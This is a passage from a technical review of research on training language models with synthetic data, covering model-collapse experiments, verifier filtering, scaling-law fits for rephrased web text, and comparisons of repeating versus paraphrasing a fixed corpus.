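Accumulation prevents runaway error, but the hundredth model, trained on a million examples, still has 63% more error than the first, which trained on 10,000 natural ones. A million natural examples would have cut the error to 0.0001. The bound is reassuring about a web accidentally polluted with model output, but in this setting a developer gains nothing by generating the data on purpose.

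The results look better in the language experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the original data was synthetic. In each round, the researchers sampled a dataset of the same size from the model and either added it to the earlier data or replaced the earlier data with it. The table shows the loss on original stories.

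| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacement was especially harmful at the low temperature, as the theory of thinned tails predicts. Even when the synthetic dataset grew to the size of the accumulated one, replacement still raised the smallest model's loss to 2.18, so the amount of data explains only part of the difference.

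With accumulation, the loss fell in every case. This may be partly because the first models had trained too little. They made one pass over the stories, which for the largest model is fewer than four tokens per parameter. A side experiment supports this. With a fifth of the stories, one pass gave a loss of 2.56, and adding three rounds of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28. Three passes over the same fifth, with no synthetic data, gave 1.99. Repeating the original stories therefore lowered the loss more than adding synthetic ones, and took less training. When every model made three passes, synthetic data lowered the loss further, to 1.87, but those models also trained for longer.

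Results for other kinds of data were mixed. For a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, the loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation. For a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, trained on celebrity faces, replacement eventually led the model to generate the same face every time. Accumulation preserved the main variation, but the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses became rare. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that in an earlier image experiment, with a different model and much less data, results deteriorated quickly even with accumulation.

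Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute each round, so Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, trained each model on a fixed-size random sample of it. If every round adds the same amount of data, natural data makes up only a tenth of the tenth model's sample. In five settings, including small language models trained on TinyStories, the loss was higher than when models trained on all the accumulated data and lower than when each round's data replaced the previous round's, and it usually levelled off.

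The same team tested when adding synthetic data helps. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, on mixtures of natural examples from an instruction dataset and responses generated by an already fine-tuned copy of the model. With 1,024 natural examples or fewer, adding around 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more natural examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised it. This fits the earlier result that a generator's output mainly helps people who have much less natural data than the generator was trained on. However, the team weighted all examples equally, and giving the synthetic ones less weight might have avoided some of the increase in loss.

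### Checking the output before reusing it

None of these experiments included a check on the quality of the synthetic data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) added a verifier, a program or model that selects which synthetic examples to keep.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on 200,000 correct examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one met that standard for 60% of the matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely met it for only 19%, so its ratings were not a reliable way to pick out a good answer.

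Models trained on 10 million unchecked answers from a generator, 50 times the size of the generator's training set, did worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier removed every answer that was off by more than 1%, accuracy nearly doubled.

The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that a share p of the generator's answers is wrong, and that the verifier keeps a share φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the selected data if (1-p)φ is greater than pψ, or equivalently if:

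p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that a simple classifier choosing between two labels reaches perfect accuracy with unlimited synthetic data if most of the answers selected by a verifier are right. If most are wrong, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth. A generator that is wrong 60% of the time is good enough if the verifier keeps 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, because two thirds of the selected answers are then right.

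For the eigenvalue task, where 80% of answers were wrong, the formula requires a verifier that rejects at least three quarters of the wrong answers. In practice, new models outperformed the generator when the verifier rejected a little under half of them. This is probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with two labels all wrong answers to a question are the same.

Verifiers are harder to find for ordinary text. Feng and colleagues took 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries, fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of them, and had it summarise them all. A model trained on the eighth of Llama 2's summaries that best matched the professional ones did better than a model trained on all the professional summaries. This selection used the professional summaries for every article, so a developer without them couldn't repeat it. Selecting summaries with Llama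 3 worked no better than selecting them at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Llama 2 did improve when trained on those of its own summaries that it could best predict, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the new articles.

Verification avoids the ceilings described earlier by adding information that the generator lacks or can't use, but a weak verifier imposes its own ceiling. In one simulation, training on about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than training on more, presumably because the learner began to pick up the verifier's mistakes.

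In later theoretical work, *Escaping Collapse* (Babakniya, 2025) analyses how much curation a model needs to keep improving over repeated rounds. The analysis uses ideas from boosting, a method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a learner whose own past output keeps reappearing in its training data. It finds that counterparts of data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering work in some cases and fail in others.

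### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Much of the apparent disagreement is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, which fall into three groups:

- **Loss on natural data:** it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit over the generations.
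- **Distribution of the output:** it loses variety, loses or merges whole categories, loses rare cases, or includes things that never occur in natural data.
- **Scaling:** the relationship between the amount of data and the loss changes.

The scaling definition of collapse is the relevant one for whether synthetic data scales like natural data, and it can lead to a different conclusion from the other definitions. In the regression model, accumulation keeps the error bounded, so it avoids collapse as Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it. But a hundred times more data doesn't lower the error, so the model has collapsed by the scaling definition.

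The scaling definition can also make a tiny effect sound dramatic. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. But by the formula from *Strong Model Collapse*, the floor at 0.1% is a hundredth of the floor at 1%, which is already tiny.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the Nature experiment's results, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They count this as collapse only in the sense that later models produced text the original model would never have written. They expect future models to lose some rare material but not to become useless, and they leave open how scaling laws will change. Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are partly defending their own position, but their point about definitions is still valid.

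### Why one careful round is different

In most of these chains, each model learns from a generator of the same size that trained on no more natural data than the first model did, so the learner gains little from its output. Developers who make synthetic data on purpose usually have a very different setup, and often use a large generator to produce data for a smaller model. With n = 1 in the regression formula, a generator that trained on 100 times as much data as the learner adds only 1% to the learner's error.

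The chains also lack the source documents that rephrasing relies on. The TinyStories models wrote new stories without a source text, and OPT-125M only continued a passage it was given. Except in the work on verification, the experiments train on the model's output without filtering it.

Scale is another difference. The largest model trained from scratch in the work above had 126 million parameters, and its original dataset was about 3,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Some newer work instead continues pretraining existing models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), for example, does this repeatedly with synthetic biographies, but it studies bias rather than scaling.

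However, limiting synthetic training to a single round is becoming harder. A generator trained on recent web text has learned partly from older models' output, so its training data may already contain some of the errors that build up over generations.

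## Language models trained from scratch on natural, synthetic and mixed text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports a controlled study of a single round of synthetic training. A team mostly from Meta and Virginia Tech trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, each with one pass over the data, and fitted scaling laws to the results.

The natural data was English text from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, with no filtering for quality. The generator was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. It read pages from the same archive and produced three kinds of text:

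- articles, which restate a page in the style of Wikipedia
- question-answer lists, which are meant to cover everything on the page
- textbooks, for which the generator wrote a ten-chapter outline from a page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone

One of the sample pages advertises a Porsche part with "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The article version keeps this fact, but the question-answer version garbles it by giving the stock unit's cooling area as 100% more than the stock unit's. The textbooks lose far more detail, because a chapter can include only details that are in the outline.

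The team trained models on ten datasets. One was entirely web text, and in the others, one of three kinds of synthetic text made up 33%, 67% or 100% of the tokens, with web text making up the rest. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The team averaged validation loss over Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text, including patents, court opinions, medical papers, novels and film subtitles.

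### Form and exponent

The team first varied the amount of text for models with 1 billion parameters. They fitted the formula E + B/D^β to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, then used it to predict the loss for six of the training sets at 200 billion tokens. The average error was 0.41%. Next, they kept the text at 50 billion tokens and varied the model size. Curves fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the loss at 3 billion with an average error of 0.30%.

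So synthetic and mixed text follow the same form of curve as natural text, at least over this range. But the check is not very strict. An error of 0.41% is about 0.012 in the loss, and on the web-text curve, going from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.043.

The losses below are calculated from the fitted constants in the appendix. The floors are for a model with 1 billion parameters, so they include the extra loss from its limited size. The last column is an extrapolation.

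| Training text | Exponent β | Floor | Loss at 10 billion tokens | At 100 billion | At 1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.56 | 2.83 | 3.31 | 2.96 | 2.86 |
| 33% articles | 0.49 | 2.50 | 3.09 | 2.70 | 2.57 |
| 67% articles | 0.51 | 2.54 | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| 100% articles | 0.49 | 2.75 | 3.43 | 2.97 | 2.82 |
| 33% question-answer | 0.50 | 2.55 | 3.08 | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| 67% question-answer | 0.48 | 2.54 | 3.11 | 2.73 | 2.60 |
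| 100% question-answer | 0.45 | 2.70 | 3.39 | 2.95 | 2.79 |
| 33% textbooks | 0.45 | 2.61 | 3.35 | 2.88 | 2.71 |
| 67% textbooks | 0.43 | 2.74 | 3.56 | 3.05 | 2.85 |
| 100% textbooks | 0.38 | 3.27 | 4.20 | 3.65 | 3.43 |

Web text has the highest exponent of all ten, so its loss approaches its floor fastest. But the mixtures with rephrased text have lower loss at every budget, because their floors are about 0.3 lower. The gap between exponents of 0.49 and 0.56 is weak evidence of a real difference, since raising the exponent and the floor together gives nearly the same curve over the tested range. The exponent for textbook data, 0.38, is harder to explain this way.

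### The exchange rate

According to the team, a mixture with one third rephrased text reaches the same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster at large budgets. The fitted curves show how much this depends on the budget:

| Web text (billion tokens) | 33% articles, for the same loss (billion tokens) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 20.2 | 9.9 |
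| 1,000 (extrapolated) | 27 | 37 |

With about 34 billion tokens, the mixture reaches the floor of the web-text curve, which no amount of web text would get below. The speed-up therefore has no single value and grows without limit as the web-text budget increases. The range of 5 to 10 corresponds to web-text budgets of roughly 100 billion to 200 billion tokens.

Rephrased text on its own has no such advantage. By the same curves, 100 billion tokens of articles are equivalent to 93 billion tokens of web text, and 100 billion tokens of question-answer lists are equivalent to 126 billion. The differences in loss behind these figures are about the same size as the prediction error.

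The value of a synthetic token depends heavily on whether it is mixed with natural text. The mixture's 16.5 billion tokens, about 11 billion natural and 5.4 billion synthetic, are as effective as 100 billion natural tokens. Each synthetic token in the mixture is therefore worth about 16 natural ones, while a token of the same kind of text is worth about 0.9 natural tokens when used alone. A formula with one fixed token effectiveness η can't describe both cases.

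Training on textbooks alone works worse than training on web text. At 10 billion tokens, each textbook token is worth 0.16 web tokens. At 100 billion, it is worth 0.04, so the whole dataset is equivalent to only 4 billion tokens of web text. A mixture with 33% textbooks starts out behind web text but overtakes it at around 20 billion tokens. The 67% mixture stays behind throughout the tested range. Its fitted curve would cross the web-text curve at around 650 billion tokens, but that is too far beyond the data to be strong evidence.

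### More text or larger models

Synthetic data seems to compare better with web text as the amount of training text grows than as models grow. With 1 billion parameters, the 33% article mixture's lead over web text grows from 0.23 at 10 billion tokens to 0.27 at 100 billion. With 50 billion tokens, its lead shrinks from 0.28 at 1 billion parameters to 0.26 at 3 billion, and the curves imply a lead of 0.20 at 100 billion. The 33% textbook mixture leads by 0.07 at both 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but the curves imply that it would eventually lose this lead as models grow. They also imply that articles alone would fall 0.10 behind web text by 100 billion parameters.

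This agrees with the theory that larger models learn more of the errors in synthetic data. The team also sees it as consistent with developers' use of synthetic data mainly for smaller models or for particular phases of training. However, developers wouldn't train a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, which is half a token per parameter, when the compute-optimal ratio is about 20. The team extrapolated even further, to 400 billion parameters. Developers normally increase text and model size together, so the two trends would have opposing effects, and the separate fits don't show which effect is larger.

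### The 30% figure

To find the best synthetic fraction, the team trained about 400 more models, with 200 million to 1 billion parameters, on 1 billion to 50 billion tokens. They report that the best fraction for articles was about 30% at every scale tested. For question-answer lists, it fell from around 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in the larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the best fraction for rephrased text.

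The 30% figure is imprecise because this search tested only fractions of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100%. With nothing tested between 20% and 50%, the figure must come from interpolation or from the main runs at 33%. It is safer to conclude that the best fraction for rephrased text lies between 20% and 50%.

The exact fraction of synthetic data matters little for rephrased text. At 100 billion tokens, increasing the share of articles from 33% to 67% raises the loss by 0.02, but both mixtures have a loss about 0.25 lower than web text alone. The same increase for textbooks raises the loss by 0.17. The search also ignores the compute needed to generate synthetic tokens, and including it may change the best fraction.

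### Why mixtures win

The team tested whether generated text resembles the test text more than raw web pages do, which could explain the results. They counted how often each token occurs in the training sets and in the test text. Web text had the token frequencies closest to those of the test text, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and covered a slightly wider range of tokens than the synthetic sets, but it did not give the lowest loss.

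The counts did show gaps in every training set, where tokens that are common in the test text are rare in the training data. These tokens cause a high loss whenever they appear. For web text, one example is the token for a full stop followed by a paragraph break. Other examples are Danish and Turkish words. Mixing sources fills some of these gaps, which helps explain why a mixture can work better than either source alone.

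Part of web text's disadvantage may therefore come from formatting. If such tokens made up 1% of the test text and a model trained on web text had an extra loss of 5 on each, they would add 0.05 to its average loss. A modest amount of neatly laid-out text would remove most of that penalty, whether a person or a model wrote it. The team doesn't estimate how much of the gap formatting explains, and notes that the running average of the loss stayed stable around the example they plotted.

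Counting single tokens also can't detect most of what rephrasing changes. A page of menu items and an article on the same subject can contain similar words, but only the article teaches a model how sentences and arguments continue.

### An unfiltered baseline

The most serious limitation of the speed-up is that it was measured against raw CommonCrawl. Developers normally remove duplicates, spam and broken text before training, and rephrasing does some of the same cleaning. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ordinary cleaning. Removing exact duplicates kept 83% of the text, and the paper's fitted curves imply that the remaining text reaches the same loss with 100 times less compute. Removing near-duplicates too increased the saving to about 300 times.

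Those ratios are probably too high, because they depend on fitted floors between 0.05 and 0.5. A floor of 0.05 would mean that an ideal model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 95%. But even a small part of that saving would be comparable to the gain from rephrasing. The experiment shows that mixing in rephrased text is much better than using raw web text alone, but it doesn't show how much rephrased text adds to text that a developer has already cleaned.

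The team also measured only loss, and acknowledges that it should have added benchmarks. This could understate the value of textbooks in particular, since their supporters mainly expect them to improve reasoning, and the test text contains no mathematics or code. All the textbooks came from one generator and one set of prompts, and textbooks written in a better way might have performed less poorly.

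### What changes the exponent

If ordinary filtering also changes the exponent, a different exponent for synthetic text isn't a sign of anything peculiar to generated text. Ardalani and colleagues, who include most of the same people, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of CommonCrawl. Fourteen are filtered in various ways, and nine contain the same three kinds of synthetic text. Models trained on the filtered sets had up to 8 billion parameters and used up to 40 billion tokens, while those trained on the sets with synthetic text had up to 3 billion parameters and used up to 200 billion tokens.

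They fitted the full formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to each version. The table gives some of the results. Its upper and lower halves come from different ranges of data, so results should be compared only within each half.

| Training text | α | A | β | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text, with duplicates | 0.39 | 3,212 | 0.171 | 442 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 0.34 | 2,472 | 0.156 | 157 | 0.05 |
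| Near-duplicates removed, strict match | 0.36 | 2,445 | 0.174 | 270 | 0.26 |
| Near-duplicates removed, loose match | 0.38 | 3,247 | 0.160 | 187 | 0.13 |
| Unfiltered web text | 0.38 | 3,367 | 0.321 | 4,202 | 1.42 |
| 33% question-answer | 0.41 | 5,445 | 0.341 | 4,791 | 1.41 |
| 67% question-answer | 0.48 | 14,201 | 0.337 | 4,194 | 1.53 |
| 100% question-answer | 0.47 | 14,378 | 0.291 | 1,586 | 1.43 |

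None of these interventions changes only a constant. Removing duplicates comes closest, cutting B by 39% to 64% while changing β by less than 10%. Question-answer text has a clearer effect on the exponents. When used alone, it lowers β from 0.32 to 0.29, so extra text helps less, and raises α from 0.38 to 0.47. The mixtures have a slightly higher β than web text, but the fits at 1 billion parameters gave them a lower one, so the direction of that effect is uncertain.

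Small differences in exponent are not very reliable. For the filtered text with duplicates, another table in the same paper gives β as 0.195 instead of 0.171, and this gap is larger than any change from removing duplicates reported above. The constants also tend to rise with their exponents, with a rank correlation between B and β across training sets of 0.96 for filters and 0.97 for synthetic data. A higher exponent lowers the loss and a higher constant raises it, so much of the apparent change cancels out.

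The remaining differences can still affect decisions about training. Ardalani and colleagues found that the curves often cross, so the best training set in a small experiment may not be the best at full scale. At the compute used for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the best number of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of up to 182 between the laws fitted for different filters. Some of that spread must come from unstable fits.

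They examined the instability by fitting the standard formula to 299 pairs of training and test sets. In 59% of the fits, the floor fell below 0.1. The problem was worst when the test text was very different from the training text, or when there were fewer than 30 runs to fit. They then added a penalty that pulls the floor towards a value based on the entropy of the test text and its divergence from the training text. This cut the failures to 3.3%, and the differences between filters persisted. That supports their claim that data quality changes the scaling law, though the floors now partly reflect the assumption built into the penalty.

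### Which floor is lower

The third of the four questions is whether synthetic data leads to the same floor. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it fairly clearly does not. At 200 billion tokens, the loss is about 2.92 with web text and 2.64 with 33% articles. The loss with web text would have to fall another 0.28 to match, but its curve has only 0.09 left to fall.

The answer is much less certain for an unlimited model trained on unlimited text. The team's joint fit, based on about 700 runs, predicts a lower minimum loss for every mixture than for web text, with the lowest for 33% articles. It also predicts a lower minimum for textbooks alone than for web text, which is surprising because textbooks had much higher loss in every other comparison.

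*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* gives conflicting accounts of the floor for question-answer text alone. One passage calls it the exception to the rule that synthetic data has a lower floor than web text, while another ranks its floor second to web text's, which would make it lower. The other fits don't resolve this. With 1 billion parameters and unlimited text, the floor is 2.70 for question-answer text and 2.83 for web text. With 50 billion tokens and an unlimited model, it is 2.69 for question-answer text and 2.49 for web text. In the joint fit by Ardalani and colleagues, the floors are 1.43 and 1.42, effectively a tie.

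The separate fits can also be used to estimate the joint floor. If the standard formula holds, it equals the floor for a fixed model size plus the floor for a fixed amount of text, minus the loss where the two fits meet, at 1 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. This gives about 2.3 for web text, articles alone and question-answer lists alone, 2.7 for textbooks alone, and 1.9 to 2.2 for the six mixtures. The mixtures again have the lowest floors, but textbooks, which previously had a lower floor than web text, now have the highest. In the fits by Ardalani and colleagues, the mixtures' advantage disappears too, since 67% question-answer text has the highest floor of the four. These experiments therefore can't establish which data has the lowest floor for very large models.

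### Testing the collapse predictions

The team concludes that rephrased text shows no sign of model collapse, while textbook-style text shows the predicted pattern. The conclusion about rephrased text is right for the scales tested, but the one about textbook-style text is right only when models train on that text alone, not on the mixtures.

Only the textbooks closely match the theory that sampling thins the tail of rare facts. In the lookup-table model, sampling at a temperature of τ multiplies the exponent by τ. The team sampled at 0.7, so the exponent should fall from 0.56 for web text to 0.39, and the fitted value for textbooks is 0.38. Articles and question-answer lists came from the same generator at the same temperature but had higher exponents, 0.49 and 0.45, as expected if their source documents supply many of the rare facts. The close match for textbooks is probably partly luck,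 because the exponents are uncertain and the team also used a top-p of 0.95, which cuts off some of the tail.

The textbook mixtures show almost the opposite of the pattern the theory predicts, in which a generator's output helps at first and holds the learner back later, when the generator runs out of new facts. The 33% mixture does worse than web text at small budgets and better at large ones. The team counts the high loss at small budgets as a sign of collapse, but a difference in style is a simpler explanation, because a small model that spends a third of its training on textbooks gets less training on patents and film subtitles.

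The regression theory in *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that the floor rises with the square of the synthetic share. For textbooks, the floors at 1 billion parameters are 2.83, 2.61, 2.74 and 3.27 as the share goes from zero to 100%. The last three rise increasingly steeply, as the theory predicts, but the initial drop contradicts it. The drop probably occurs because raw web pages don't match the test text, while the theory assumes that natural data does.

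Ardalani and colleagues also tested whether word frequencies predict the data exponent, as some theories based on Zipf's law suggest. If tokens behaved like the facts in the lookup table, a Zipf exponent of z would give a data exponent of 1 - 1/z. Two of their filtered sets have Zipf exponents of 1.06 and 1.39, which would imply data exponents of 0.06 and 0.28, but the fitted values are 0.186 and 0.181. Across 12 filtered sets, the correlation between the Zipf exponent and β was close to zero. The lookup-table model may still be right about facts, since tokens aren't facts, but it evidently can't be applied by counting words.

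The absence of collapse with rephrased text is also weaker evidence than it seems. Under the regression theory, a generator whose only flaw is limited training data has a clear effect only when the learner trains on far more text than the generator did. If one third of the learner's text is synthetic, it needs about nine times as much. Mistral, the generator here, almost certainly trained on far more than the 200 billion tokens used in these runs, so they would not have shown this kind of collapse even if the theory were exactly right.

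## Stretching a fixed corpus with paraphrases

The models trained on web text in those experiments never ran out of new pages. A developer who has used all the available text can either paraphrase it or train on the same documents again. Repetition doesn't require a generator, so paraphrasing is worthwhile only if it works better.

### What a repeated token is worth

Most work on repetition starts from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which covers more than 400 runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. It finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. Later passes helped less and less. By the study's formula, a corpus of U tokens with R extra passes is worth this many fresh tokens:

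U + U·R*·(1 - e^(-R/R*))

The fitted value of R* is about 15. The first few repeats therefore count almost as much as new data, but even unlimited repetition makes a corpus equivalent to at most about 16 times as much unique data.

This formula lets the loss level off but never rise. In practice it does rise, because a model that sees the same text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting other text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They keep the standard scaling formula, count every repeated token as fresh, and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version the penalty is:

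P·R·N/U

P is a fitted constant, and doubling the model size or halving the corpus doubles the penalty. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the best choice under a more detailed version of the law is a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, compared with 950 million parameters and seven passes under the 2023 formula. The team trained both, and the larger model reached a lower perplexity (17.7 versus 19.3).

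Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured more directly how many fresh tokens a repeated token is worth. For each model size, they recorded the loss after one pass over different amounts of fresh text, then used those results to find how much fresh text would give the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

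The best number of passes depended on whether the corpus grew with the model. When every model had the same 1 billion tokens of web text, the best number dropped from 15 passes at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4.

Repetition also works much better with the right weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. Lovelace and colleagues used ten times the standard value and cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that the best value was 30 times standard practice. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their runs probably understate how much repetition a well-tuned model can tolerate. Comparing paraphrasing with badly tuned repetition will make paraphrasing look better than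 it is.

### A formula with a ceiling

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin and colleagues compared repeating data with paraphrasing it, using the same models of up to 600 million parameters and natural corpora of 30 million to 30 billion tokens. A small model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document. Each paraphrase was randomly assigned to be a set of questions, a mathematical treatment (or a wiki-style article where mathematics didn't fit), a list of frequently asked questions, or a table. The models then made one pass over the natural documents and the paraphrases together. The team tuned the learning rate and weight decay and measured the loss on held-out natural documents. They didn't count the compute used to generate the paraphrases.

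Their scaling law counts D natural tokens and D' extra ones as D + ηD' fresh tokens. The token effectiveness η turned out to fall as D' grew, and the team describes the combined worth of the extra tokens as:

ηD' = R*·D·(1 - e^(-D'/(R*·D)))

This has the same shape as the 2023 formula for repetition. When D' is small, each extra token counts as nearly one fresh token. As D' grows, the total approaches R* times the size of the corpus and stops there. The difference is that R* now varies with the corpus and the model:

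R* = K·(D/N)^ρ·N^σ

For paraphrasing, the fitted values are ln K = 30.50, ρ = -1.52 and σ = -1.30. For a model with 100 million parameters and 20 natural tokens per parameter, ln R* is 30.50 - 1.52·ln(20) - 1.30·ln(100,000,000), or about 2.0, so R* is about 7.4. Unlimited paraphrases of the model's 2 billion natural tokens would be worth about 7.4 further corpora of the same size.

The table repeats the calculation for larger models, still at 20 tokens per parameter. It uses the fitted values 10.93, -0.42 and -0.41 for repetition. The last two columns give the drop in loss compared with a single pass over the natural text.

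| Model size | Corpus (billion tokens) | R*, paraphrasing | R*, repetition | Largest drop in loss, paraphrasing | Largest drop in loss, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 600 million | 12 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 140 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.08 |

At this ratio, paraphrasing has the higher ceiling only for models below about 94 million parameters. Its advantage is statistically clear below 50 million, and repetition is clearly better above 190 million. With less natural text per parameter, paraphrasing stays competitive in larger models, and at 600 million parameters the two are hard to tell apart below about 8 tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above, but their 7-billion row is an extrapolation to a model almost 12 times larger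 than any they trained.

The growing corpus causes the whole decline in the ceiling R* across the table, where the corpus and the model grow together. Collecting the terms in the formula shows that R* is proportional to D^(-1.52)·N^(0.22), so for a fixed corpus, a larger model has a slightly higher ceiling. The table therefore doesn't show that large models can't use paraphrases.

The decline is steep enough that a bigger corpus gains less from paraphrasing even in absolute terms. From the smallest corpus to the largest, the ceilings in the table amount to about 15 billion, 9 billion and 4 billion extra tokens for paraphrasing, and 17 billion, 48 billion and 204 billion for repetition. In the theory of surrogate data, an unlimited supply from one source is also worth a fixed number of natural samples, however many the learner already has. The fit may mean that paraphrases supply something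 limited, such as exposure to tidy explanatory prose, which a larger natural corpus already contains enough of.

### How far to trust the ceiling

The experiment may have put paraphrasing at a disadvantage. Each model saw the natural documents once, no matter how many paraphrases the team added. With 16 paraphrases of roughly the original length, natural text makes up about 6% of the training tokens. In the experiments with plentiful web text, the best mixtures were between 20% and 50% synthetic. A shortage of natural text may therefore explain part of the ceiling. A developer could fix that by repeating the originals alongside the paraphrases, but Qin and colleagues didn't test this.

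The fit is also too imprecise to support the figure for 7 billion parameters. When the team fitted the law to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8%. At 600 million parameters, that is a loss error of about 0.2, more than the benefit of paraphrasing in the table. With all sizes included, the typical error for paraphrase runs was 2.4%, or about 0.065, which is still 20 times the predicted benefit at 7 billion parameters.

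Chai and Xiong's more basic objection is that inferring η from a fitted curve magnifies small errors in the loss. Where the curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte can considerably change the inferred amount of data. Qin and colleagues found that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, whereas Chai and Xiong found that they gain value. In Chai and Xiong's data, the trend disappeared when they inferred η from a fitted law and reappeared when they read it off measured losses. Weight decay, which only Qin and colleagues used, might explain some of the disagreement.

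A formula of this kind also can't predict a higher loss than a single pass over the natural text would give, but about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with one.

Results from larger models also point the other way. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* tests the SynPro method on models with about 2 natural tokens per parameter. A generator with about 1 billion parameters rephrases and reformats each document, for example as a question and answer. Whenever the model being trained stops improving, reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to produce text the model has yet to learn from.

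With 2 billion parameters and 4 billion natural tokens, the SynPro model matched the accuracy expected from one pass over about 74 billion fresh tokens, 18 times the corpus. The formula by Qin and colleagues puts the limit here at 6 times the corpus. For repetition alone, it puts the limit at about 7 times, and the measured figure was 5.5. So the formula is reasonably accurate for repetition at this size but badly underestimates this form of paraphrasing.

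The comparison isn't exact, because SynPro's figures come from accuracy on nine benchmarks rather than loss. Its model also beat one trained on an equal number of unique natural tokens, by 58.6% to 57.8%, but the advantage came largely from questions about science and everyday knowledge. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, it scored 53.9%, below the other model's 56.5%. Some of the gain probably comes from practice with questions and answers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 22-billion-parameter model also did better with 32% rewritten text than with natural text alone, though natural text was plentiful in that experiment.

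### Thirty-two rephrases per document

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested repetition under more favorable conditions and allowed both paraphrases and repeats in the same run. They wanted to train the best possible 300-million-parameter model from 164,000 web documents, totalling 200 million tokens, regardless of how much compute training took. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each document as a Wikipedia-style article up to 32 times.

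The team trained each model on two streams of text. One contained only the natural documents, and the other contained all the rephrases plus one copy of each natural document. For each number of rephrases, the team searched for the best learning rate, weight decay, number of passes over the natural stream and share of training data from each stream. Using two streams makes it possible to add rephrases without reducing how often the model sees the originals.

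With repetition alone, the tuned model reached a loss of 3.55 on held-out web text. The loss fell with each increase in the number of rephrases, reaching 3.41 at 32 rephrases, where it appeared to level off. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose by 5%.

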